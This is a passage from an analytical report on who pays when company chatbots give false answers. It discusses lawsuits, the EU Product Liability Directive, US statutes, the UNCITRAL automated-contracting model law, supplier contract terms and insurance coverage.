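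Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, will probably need to show only negligence if the court treats it as a private business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that a Google AI Overview said the state's attorney general had sued several solar lenders, including Wolf River. There was no such lawsuit against the company. Wolf River also alleges that it lost specific business because of the statements, so its case on damages is more concrete than Walters's or Starbuck's. In June 2025 Google moved the case to federal court, and Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reported that the judge had scheduled a pretrial conference for 23 July. Of these American claimants, Wolf River most closely resembles the baggage-handling firm.

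### Medical and legal advice

Bad advice harms the person who receives it, and the loss can be far larger than the fare in *Moffatt*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate and dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that this led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. To recover damages, he will probably have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism or made it less serious, which requires medical evidence as well as a record of the chats.

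An airline chatbot that gives advice on blood thinners is acting outside its job in a way that ChatGPT is not, because ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject. If the airline had instructed its bot to refuse medical questions, it could cite that instruction as evidence of care. A claimant could cite the same instruction as evidence that the airline foresaw the danger, and ask how thoroughly it had tested whether the bot complied.

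Legal advice can also harm the recipient's opponent. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that OpenAI practised law without a licence when ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer wants compensation for the cost of dealing with her filings. A company in this position has no contract with the chatbot's operator, so no terms of service limit what it can claim.

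American officials have mainly targeted how companies present such bots. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer." The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. It agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers, and to stop comparing its service to a human lawyer without evidence. In August 2025 the attorney general of Texas began investigating Meta and Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, over bots that allegedly posed as licensed mental health professionals.

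The Hamm judgment against Aesthetify includes a finding about false qualifications, which the bot attributed to the company's doctors and not to itself. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, notes that the bot called the two directors, both doctors, "specialists in aesthetic medicine," a title they did not hold. The judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, records that the website never described the directors as specialists but did advertise that some of the company's current or former doctors were. The bot may have transferred those doctors' titles to the directors, in which case accurate documents alone would not have prevented the error.

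### Why the remedy matters

A court order to stop repeating a false statement gives a company a strong reason to correct that one statement. The cheapest way to comply is often to block the claimant's name or add a correct answer to the bot's instructions. After the Hamburg order, heise asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact and received the correct answer. That test doesn't show that Grok had become more accurate about the other organisations on the list. An order without damages also costs the company about the same whether ten people or ten million saw the falsehood. It leaves the victim to bear the loss of any business already gone.

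Suppose an airline's bot makes false accusations that cost other firms £1 million a year in lost contracts, and the airline could prevent nearly all of them by spending £200,000 a year on checking replies. If courts issue only a few injunctions a year, costing the airline a total of £60,000 in legal fees and corrections, it saves money by waiting for complaints. If it expects to pay even a quarter of the firms' losses in damages, or £250,000 a year, it saves money by checking replies.

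The precautions the airline would pay for depend on the fault rule. When a company is liable only if it knew about a falsehood, it gains most from a complaints desk that can get the bot corrected quickly. Google's handling of the Munich publishers' email shows what to avoid. When negligence is enough for liability, testing before launch is also valuable because it helps prevent false statements and helps show a court that the company took care. In a German claim for an injunction, testing helps only if it prevents the statement.

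A settlement is harder to interpret because its price depends on what the claimant might win, the legal costs and the publicity the company wants to avoid. Its terms may have little to do with accuracy. Meta could end its dispute with Starbuck without any court deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. When terms are confidential, other companies and their insurers also can't use the amount to estimate the next claim. Public awards would be more useful, but Techyes, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in October 2025 that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

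## Statutes that assign liability in advance

Courts decide who pays after a loss, one dispute at a time, but a legislature can set the rule in advance so that a company knows it before launching a chatbot. The European Union's new law on defective products does this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It could help a passenger injured by a chatbot's advice, but not one who loses money because a chatbot misstated a refund rule.

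### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Like the 1985 directive it replaces, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes producers pay for defective products without proof of fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software firms, notes that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a customer's phone or on a distant server, and whether or not the customer pays for it.

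The manufacturer of an AI system includes its developer, any company that has the system made for it, and any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the system. An airline that offers a chatbot under its own brand is therefore probably a manufacturer, even if a vendor built the chatbot. The vendor is also a manufacturer because it developed the chatbot, and the model provider may be liable as the maker of a defective component. An injured passenger can claim the whole loss from any liable company, which can then try to recover a share from the others. The model provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished chatbot.

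Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. In his view she is not a manufacturer, because she supplies her clients with letters, not software. She remains liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules.

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The claimant doesn't have to show carelessness, as Liang had to in Hangzhou, but an outsider may still struggle to prove a defect in a language model. The directive therefore eases the burden in several ways:

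- Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include chat logs and test results. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
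- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption.

Only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of data not used for work. Compensation covers the financial consequences of that damage, such as lost wages. People cannot claim for *pure economic loss*, which is money lost without any of these kinds of damage.

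### A wrong refund answer and a dangerous dose

Moffatt's claim against Air Canada would fail under the directive because the false answer about bereavement fares cost money but didn't harm anyone's health, property or data. The answer probably wouldn't make the chatbot defective either, because the test is whether a product is safe, not how well it does its job. The baggage-handling firm couldn't use the directive because it is a company.

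Software that handles money raises the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear any losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. The directive wouldn't make the agent's seller repay them, but it leaves national contract and negligence law in place, so a European customer in Moffatt's position could still sue on those grounds.

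Suppose the passenger who asked about a blood thinner takes the dose the chatbot recommended and suffers internal bleeding. His treatment costs €30,000 and he loses €8,000 in wages. The directive covers both losses. He could ask the court to order disclosure of the chatbot's instructions and test records. Bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner, so proving the defect would probably establish the cause as well. The airline couldn't exclude liability in its terms of service. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not be enough to make a defective product safe, although the court could reduce the award if the passenger had been careless.

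The airline's best defence would be that its chatbot gave him information, and that information is not a product. The European Parliament and Council state this in a recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, and give media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken a similar view of printed advice in a 2021 case against the Austrian publisher Krone-Verlag. The publisher's newspaper had printed a column advising readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

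The passenger could answer that a columnist wrote the horseradish tip and the newspaper only published it, whereas the airline's own software wrote the advice about the dose. The recitals partly support him. They state that software can cause damage through its execution, and that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. His argument seems stronger, but a court could reasonably reject it, and then the directive would hardly apply to chatbots that only talk.

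It is also unclear how a court would treat a chatbot that answers safely 99,999 times and then recommends a dangerous dose. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A bottling company can't defend itself by pointing to all the bottles that didn't explode. If courts apply the same reasoning to a chatbot's answers, proof of a very low failure rate won't be a defence. If they ask how safe the public can expect the whole system to be, the same proof could show that the chatbot wasn't defective. The legal value of an output guarantee depends heavily on which approach courts take.

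A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for chatbots, because the industry has known for years that language models invent things. A company also cannot easily argue that a defect arose after launch, because it remains responsible for software and updates under its control.

### What is in force in Europe

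The old directive still governs products that were on the market before 9 December, so an airline's existing chatbot stays under the old rules unless the airline substantially modifies it. A software update can count as a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, an update counts only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. Correcting a baggage limit wouldn't qualify, but turning a baggage chatbot into a travel health adviser might.

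Each member state must also write the directive into its own law. Hungary did so in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*, and the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reports that Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October. Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that Austria had published a draft but its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Earlier in the year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed five countries with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece.

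These delays matter because a claimant generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts must read their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured passenger will have a more secure claim in Germany than in a country that has missed the deadline.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who sue under national fault rules by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output. It would not have introduced liability without fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green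 members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. That act imposes duties on AI companies, but it doesn't give a customer who loses money a claim for compensation.

### American rules against blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, usually called AB 316 after the bill that created it, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers model providers, vendors and deployers. The final Assembly vote on the bill was 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

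Air Canada and Aesthetify both lost arguments of this kind without such a statute, so AB 316 may more often save claimants some time and legal fees than change who wins.

AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to compensation. The claimant still needs a ground for suing, such as California's general duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described in its bill analysis. The defendant can still present evidence about causation and whether it could have foreseen the harm. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defendant can also argue that someone else was partly at fault, so an airline could still blame its vendor.

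The argument that AB 316 forbids is close to some that it permits. An airline can't defend itself in a California court by saying that its chatbot made up a refund rule by itself. But it can try to show that it tested the chatbot on 50,000 questions, never saw such an answer and had no reason to expect one, and that evidence could defeat a negligence claim.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, bars a company accused of breaking the consumer protection laws enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection from arguing in its defense that generative AI made the offending statement. If a Utah shop's chatbot gives a customer false information about a refund, the state can treat the statement much as if an employee had made it. The state must still prove everything else the consumer law requires, which may include the company's knowledge.

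Congress has been considering AI liability mainly for cyberattacks. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican Josh Hawley argued that companies should be held responsible for AI agents that break into other people's systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that by the next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill covering civil and criminal liability for hacking.

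The bill's prospects look poor. Most of the other Republicans at the hearing put more weight on competing with China, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Even if it became law, it would not help a customer who got a false answer about a refund, because giving a false answer is not hacking.

A different Senate draft could matter more to deployers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, those laws could include AB 316 and the Utah act.

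### When a chatbot makes a contract

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* is the text most directly relevant to discounts that a chatbot invents. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model laws on trade for countries to enact if they wish, adopted it in July 2024.

Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose." UNCITRAL adds that a court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected. The chatbot's lack of legal personality, which counted against Liang in Hangzhou, doesn't matter under Article 7.

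The words "for that purpose" give a company some room to argue. An airline that uses a chatbot to sell tickets would find it hard to disown a fare the chatbot quoted. If the chatbot only answers questions about baggage, the airline could say that it never used the system to make offers, so a £400 payment the chatbot invented was not the airline's action. A court would probably look at what the airline had set the chatbot up to do and how the chatbot appeared to customers.

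Article 8 deals with unexpected actions. Broadly, a customer can't rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The customer who haggled for the 80% discount would probably fail this test. Article 8 also treats a customer who should have noticed the mistake like one who did, which settles a point that English law leaves uncertain.

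A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. More than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce (UN Information Service, 2024), but it is unclear whether any country has yet enacted this one. Businesses may not have to wait. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses that companies could put into their contracts with each other. The clauses are a working draft and do not cover consumers.

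### Consumer protection

Consumer law suits ordinary chatbot errors better than product liability does, because it covers misleading statements that cost people only money. At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that AI companies could already be held to account under the American ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A false promise of a refund after travel would qualify, since it can persuade a customer to buy the ticket.

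The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned banks in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that they risk breaking the law when a chatbot gives customers inaccurate information. The report is guidance that created no new duties and applies only to financial companies.

The weakness of these rules is enforcement. Customers can't sue under the federal ban, and the commission is unlikely to pursue one airline over one wrong answer. State consumer laws often let customers sue, but few will over a fare difference of a few hundred dollars. A company whose chatbot makes many small errors may therefore pay for few of them.

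| Rule | Who pays | For which loss | Do precautions reduce liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | The developer, the company whose brand is on the chatbot, or the maker of a defective component | Injury, damage to private property, loss of private data | Only if they prevent the harm or make the product as safe as the public can expect |
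| California's AB 316, in force | Whoever is liable under other law | Any harm the other law covers | Yes, in negligence claims |
| Utah's AI act, in force | The company that broke a consumer law | Penalties or compensation under that law | Depends on that law |
| Hawley and Murphy's Senate bill, a proposal | AI developers and users | Harm from hacking | Yes, if they show that the company was not reckless |
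| UNCITRAL model law, where a country enacts it | The company that used the system to make the contract | Whatever national contract law awards | Generally no, but the company can disown surprises the customer should have recognised |
| US federal ban on deceptive practices, in force | The company that misled customers | Mainly orders to stop, sometimes refunds | Mainly by preventing false statements |

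## Terms of service and contracts along the supply chain

A court or a statute may make an airline pay for its chatbot's false answer, but the airline's contracts determine how much of that money it can recover from its suppliers. Under the standard terms of several leading suppliers, it will usually recover nothing. Model providers promise to handle copyright claims over their models' output, but they don't promise that the output is true. Vendors that build on those models may not extend even the copyright promise to their own customers. Several suppliers also require the deployer to pay if someone sues the supplier over an answer.

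### What model providers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build products on its models. Anthropic provides the model "as is" and does not warrant that the output is accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must decide whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. It must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. An airline, for example, would have to tell passengers to verify any baggage limit its chatbot gave them.

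OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 similarly makes business customers solely responsible for evaluating whether the output is accurate and appropriate. OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, but not that the output will be accurate.

Each company limits most of its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic makes no such exception, although its cap applies only as far as the law allows.

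The contracts give more protection against copyright claims. Both companies promise to defend business customers against claims that the model or its output infringes intellectual property, and neither caps its liability under this promise. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic introduced its version in late 2023, joining Microsoft, Google, IBM and others. The difference makes some sense because a provider chooses its training data, so it can judge the risk of a copyright claim better than its customers can. A false answer about one airline's refunds, by contrast, depends partly on documents and instructions that the airline wrote.

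OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, list six exceptions even to the copyright promise. One removes cover if the customer used the output with products OpenAI did not provide. Since most company chatbots include such products, OpenAI could argue that this exception applies to them. Another removes cover if the customer disabled or ignored OpenAI's relevant filters or safety features. This gives deployers a financial reason to leave the filters on, but no supplier gives them a similar reason to keep the chatbot accurate.

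Some indemnities protect the provider instead. OpenAI's business customers must cover third-party claims that relate to the customer's applications or content, and the cap does not limit what they owe. The airline's chatbot is such an application, so if the baggage-handling firm sued OpenAI over the false statement about its licence, the airline would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* already covered applications but otherwise mentioned only the customer's input.

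Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims related to data they provided or to uses that break certain Anthropic rules. They would probably have to cover a claim about an answer that repeats an outdated document from the airline, but might not have to cover one about an answer the model invented.

### What chatbot vendors promise

Intercom sells Fin, a chatbot that answers customer service questions. In its terms for AI products, Intercom gives no warranties and "no indemnities with respect to Output." The deployer, by contrast, gives Intercom an indemnity with no upper limit. It does so through four provisions in two documents, the AI terms and Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025):

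1. Fin's answers count as the deployer's own data.
2. The deployer is solely responsible for the accuracy, content and legality of its data.
3. The deployer must cover any third-party claim against Intercom that relates to this data.
4. The liability cap, which is again twelve months' fees, does not apply to that promise.

The airline therefore protects Intercom against claims over statements that Intercom's own product wrote.

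Intercom promises to defend its customers if the service itself infringes intellectual property, but this promise excludes claims that result from customer data, which includes Fin's answers. A model provider may have agreed to defend Intercom against a copyright claim over the same answer, but the airline has no contract with that provider and cannot use that provider's promise. However, if Intercom hosts the airline's data in the United States, it requires the airline to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

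Intercom also forbids deployers to rely on Fin's output, or encourage others to rely on it, without independently evaluating its accuracy, for example through human review. Helpshift's *Product Specific Terms* contain almost the same rule for another customer service product. Companies buy these bots largely so that employees don't have to read every reply. A deployer could argue that testing the bot before launch counts as evaluating its accuracy, and Intercom makes deployers responsible for that testing in a guide for customers' legal teams. On a strict reading, though, almost any unsupervised use breaks the rule, and Intercom's *Terms & Policies* let it suspend an account for a violation.

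Zendesk (2025), another large vendor, likewise limits its own indemnity to intellectual property, caps most other liability at twelve months' fees, and requires customers to indemnify it without a cap for claims about their "service data." It goes further than Intercom in its *AI Services Addendum*, which customers sign separately, by promising to carry out commercially reasonable testing for inaccuracies and hallucinations and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Evidence that Zendesk had done no testing would prove that it had broken this promise, but a false answer alone would not. But the addendum also expressly treats the bot's output as service data, which strengthens Zendesk's right to an indemnity from the deployer when somebody sues over an answer.

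Vendors have a reasonable case for some of these terms. They don't write the airline's refund rules, and Zendesk points out that it does not control how customers deploy its product. A vendor also can't cover large losses out of small fees. But only the vendor can repair a defect in its own software, and under these contracts it pays little of the cost if it doesn't.

The terms also make failures harder to study. Intercom bars customers from publishing information about how its services perform. A deployer that measured Fin's error rate could use the result to improve its own bot but could not publish it for other deployers or for insurers trying to estimate typical losses.

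Such terms are common across the AI industry. In March 2025, Stanford's CodeX centre published figures from TermScout, a contract-rating company, showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity as standard. These figures aren't limited to vendors that sell chatbots. Researchers examined six generative AI services from an EU consumer's point of view and found that all six disclaimed assurances about quality, whether or not the user paid. A large airline can often negotiate better terms than the published ones, but negotiated contracts are usually confidential.

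### When a disclaimer binds

A deployer that can't pass a loss to its suppliers may try to leave it with the customer through a disclaimer. As a contract term, a disclaimer can exclude liability the deployer would otherwise have. It can also work as a warning, because a customer who knows an answer may be wrong has less reason to rely on it.

A contract term binds a customer only if she agreed to it, and a company that uses standard terms normally has to give reasonable notice of them beforehand. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a car park rely on conditions posted inside, because the driver had already made the contract by the time he could read them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an American appeals court held that terms linked at the bottom of a web page did not bind a shopper who had not been prompted to read or accept them.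 A chatbot disclaimer behind a similar link is therefore weak protection for the company, and one that the customer must accept before the chat begins is more likely to bind her.

Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer, even with notice, if it creates a significant imbalance at her expense, contrary to good faith. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that limit a company's duty to respect commitments made by its agents. A clause that lets an airline disown its chatbot's promises has much the same effect, although a chatbot is not legally an agent.

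The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar test. It also bars a company from excluding liability for death or injury that its negligence causes, so no disclaimer would protect an airline whose negligence led its bot to recommend a dangerous dose.

Another part of the Act could matter more for ordinary errors. If a company tells a consumer something about its service and she takes it into account when deciding to buy, the statement becomes part of the contract. The company cannot exclude liability for the statement in the small print, but it can qualify it on the same occasion, so a specific warning beside the bot's answer might work. English courts would first have to accept that the bot's answer came from the company or someone acting for it. If they did, a British passenger in Moffatt's position could hold the airline to the refund rule the bot described, without having to prove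 that the airline was careless.

Disclaimers can also matter where there is no contract. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established that English law can hold people liable for careless statements, but the bank won because it had given its advice "without responsibility." In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor carelessly valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer relied on his report despite a disclaimer. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable. It found the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because surveyors could insure against such mistakes and spread the cost among their customers. An airline whose chatbot gives wrong answers is more like the surveyor than the bank, since it can spread the cost across millions of tickets.

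None of these rules lets a disclaimer bind the baggage-handling firm, which never agreed to the airline's terms. The airline could get its vendor to share the bill, but no agreement between them can reduce what the firm may claim. A warning may still help the airline indirectly, as ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI in the Walters case.

Courts have tested chatbot disclaimers in only a few cases. The warnings in the Hangzhou case helped the company show that it had taken care. In the Aesthetify case, the court in Hamm rejected the argument that consumers already know bots make mistakes. Air Canada relied on its tariff in *Moffatt* but never produced the terms. None of these courts had to apply a liability cap or an indemnity between a deployer and its supplier. The Aesthetify judgment did not address what the company might recover from the firm that built its bot.

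The Florida pastor's claim against OpenAI could test the company's disclaimer in a case of serious injury. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes OpenAI's general consumer terms, under which people use its output at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat it as their only source of factual information. OpenAI would likely rely on this clause, but until a court rules on it, it is unclear which claims users have given up.

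A deployer has less protection than a consumer when it signs a supplier's terms, because consumer law doesn't apply to it. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires some standard terms between businesses to be reasonable. But a British airline that accepts Zendesk's published agreement also accepts Californian law, so it probably can't use the Act.

### Vendors that promise more

Some vendors charge only for successful conversations. Zendesk (2026) announced in May that it would price its AI agents solely on outcomes it "verifiably resolves." Forrester judged in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* that this aligns the pricing with business outcomes. Intercom also charges per outcome on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and another listing there charges $1.50 per automated resolution. Neither listing allows refunds unless the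 law requires them.

Charging per resolution gives a vendor a reason to resolve more cases, but not necessarily to resolve them correctly. A vendor charging $1.50 a resolution might well have been paid for the answer that misled Moffatt, because the problem emerged only after the conversation had ended. The pricing can even reward guessing, since the vendor may be paid when its bot gives a plausible wrong answer but not when the bot hands a question it can't answer to an employee.

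Other vendors offer refunds. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) is open to new customers, except those on startup and other promotional plans. The customer must use Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and request the refund within 90 days of subscribing. Intercom refunds only what the customer spent on Fin, up to $1 million, and only once. A company that has spent $9,000 can recover at most $9,000, even if one of Fin's answers cost it $100,000.

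Intercom makes a larger promise to companies in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month. According to Fin's website, Intercom will pay them $1 million if they join its "Success Program" and Fin resolves less than 65% of their conversations. At an assumed price of $1 a resolution, a company with exactly 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $1.95 million a year, so $1 million would be about half its annual fees. Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 76%, 11 points above the threshold. It could still have to pay some customers, because Lightspeed, a customer quoted on the website, reports that Fin resolves "up to 65%."

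This guarantee shows that a vendor will risk a large sum on software that sometimes fails, provided it can measure the failure rate. Intercom can easily count resolutions across more than two million conversations a month and set the threshold below its average. A similar guarantee of accuracy would require someone to check a sample of answers, and both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as wrong.

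Smaller vendors make comparable offers. Fini (2025) lets a new enterprise customer cancel and owe nothing for the first 90 days if the product misses its performance benchmarks. To qualify, the customer must handle at least a million support tickets a year and let Fini's AI deal with at least 100,000 interactions during the trial. Richpanel's *Trust · Guarantee* offers a refund based on the resolution rate, but excludes conversations outside the procedures, tools or permissions agreed at the start, so it doesn't cover many of the conversations in which a bot is likely to make off-scope statements.

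Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) also promises availability, and it counts Fin as working whenever it can generate text responses to customers. Fin would meet that standard even if it gave every airline passenger the wrong baggage limit.

None of these guarantees covers what the deployer owes to a customer or a third party. For that, the deployer needs a broader indemnity, its own insurance, or a vendor warranty backed by an insurer.

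### A $100,000 loss

Suppose an airline pays a vendor $20,000 a year for a chatbot, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The bot misstates a refund rule to several hundred passengers, and the airline has to pay them $100,000.

Under terms like Intercom's, the airline bears the whole loss because the vendor never warranted the chatbot's answers or agreed to cover losses from them. A $20,000 cap limits what the vendor owes if the airline has a valid claim, but does not entitle the airline to that amount.

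The airline would have a stronger claim if the vendor had promised reasonable testing, as Zendesk does in its addendum, but had done none. The airline would still have to prove that reasonable testing would have caught the error, and the vendor could argue that the payments to passengers are an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. If the airline won on both points, the vendor would pay $20,000 and the airline would bear the other $80,000.

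The result changes again if an indemnity covers the loss, for example if the $100,000 goes instead to a software company whose patent the vendor's program infringes. Zendesk's cap does not apply to its indemnity for such claims, so a vendor with the same terms would pay the full $100,000. Intercom does not list its own indemnity among the exceptions to its cap, so a vendor with those terms might owe only $20,000.

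If the baggage-handling firm sues the vendor and wins $100,000, and the vendor spends $30,000 on lawyers, an uncapped indemnity like the one Intercom requires would make the airline pay $130,000.

| What happens | Injured party bears | Airline pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid disclaimer defeats the passengers' claims | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The airline owes passengers for a false answer, and no warranty or indemnity covers it | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
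| The same, but the airline proves that the vendor broke a promise to test | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| A patent claim falls within an uncapped indemnity | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| A patent claim falls within a capped indemnity | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| The baggage-handling firm sues the vendor, which has an uncapped indemnity from the airline | $0 | $130,000 | $0 |

The model provider pays nothing in any of these cases. A vendor that has paid the airline $20,000 might try to recover it from the provider, but would have difficulty because the provider never warranted that the output would be accurate. The provider's liability cap would probably not prevent recovery, since it depends on everything the vendor paid for the model in a year to serve all its customers, which may be millions of dollars.

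A large airline could ask the vendor for an indemnity that covers false answers up to $100,000. If the vendor expected one such loss per hundred customers each year, it would need an average of $1,000 from each customer to cover the losses, or 5% of the annual fee. But if one faulty update caused the same loss at 500 customers in the same week, the vendor would owe $50 million, five times what those customers pay it in a year.

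## What insurance policies cover and exclude

An airline that owes passengers $100,000 for its chatbot's wrong answers, and can't recover the money from its vendor, will probably turn to its existing insurance. It bought those policies to cover injuries, professional mistakes and hacking, and older ones rarely mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this silent cover for AI losses with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies, and they are now doing much the same with AI, but faster.

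### Older policies

Most American companies carry a *general liability* policy as their basic liability insurance. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation. The airline could claim under Coverage A if a passenger follows the bot's advice on blood thinners and suffers internal bleeding, and under Coverage B if the baggage-handling firm sues over the false statement about its licence. A wrong answer about a refund normally falls outside both because the customer loses only money.

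Even the bleeding might not be covered, because Coverage A generally requires an accident. A Delaware court recently ruled that a group of insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits alleging that its social media platforms harm children, according to Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits*. The court reasoned that Meta had intended the design choices, so the harm that followed was not an accident. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* criticises this reasoning because manufacturers design every product intentionally. An insurer could still make the same argument against an airline that chose to launch a chatbot. The airline would have a good answer if it had instructed the bot to refuse medical questions, because that would show it did not intend the bot to recommend a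 dose.

*Professional liability* insurance, also called errors and omissions or E&O, pays when a company's careless work or advice costs someone money. It fits the refund answer much better. The insurer Chubb says technology E&O may cover negligent advice and media liability may cover defamation. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* cites Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, as saying that companies with E&O cover may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot output.

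An errors and omissions policy usually covers only the services it describes, which tend to be services the company sells to clients. A chatbot vendor's policy would describe its chatbot, but an airline may have no such policy, or one that doesn't mention answering questions about refunds. The vendor's policy doesn't help the airline much either, because it pays only what the vendor owes, and under terms like Intercom's the vendor owes nothing for a false answer.

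Cover can also be small. A broker quoted in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a repost of a *Financial Times* article, said a $5 million technology policy might pay no more than $25,000 for AI-related losses. Under such a policy, the airline would bear at least $75,000 of its $100,000 loss.

Cyber insurance is the least promising of the three because a false answer doesn't normally trigger it. Cyber insurers receive claims about chatbots, but over privacy rather than wrong answers. Andrews reports that Coalition examined nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that 5% of those about web privacy cited chatbots. The claimants alleged that chatbot providers had intercepted their conversations without consent.

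### The new exclusions

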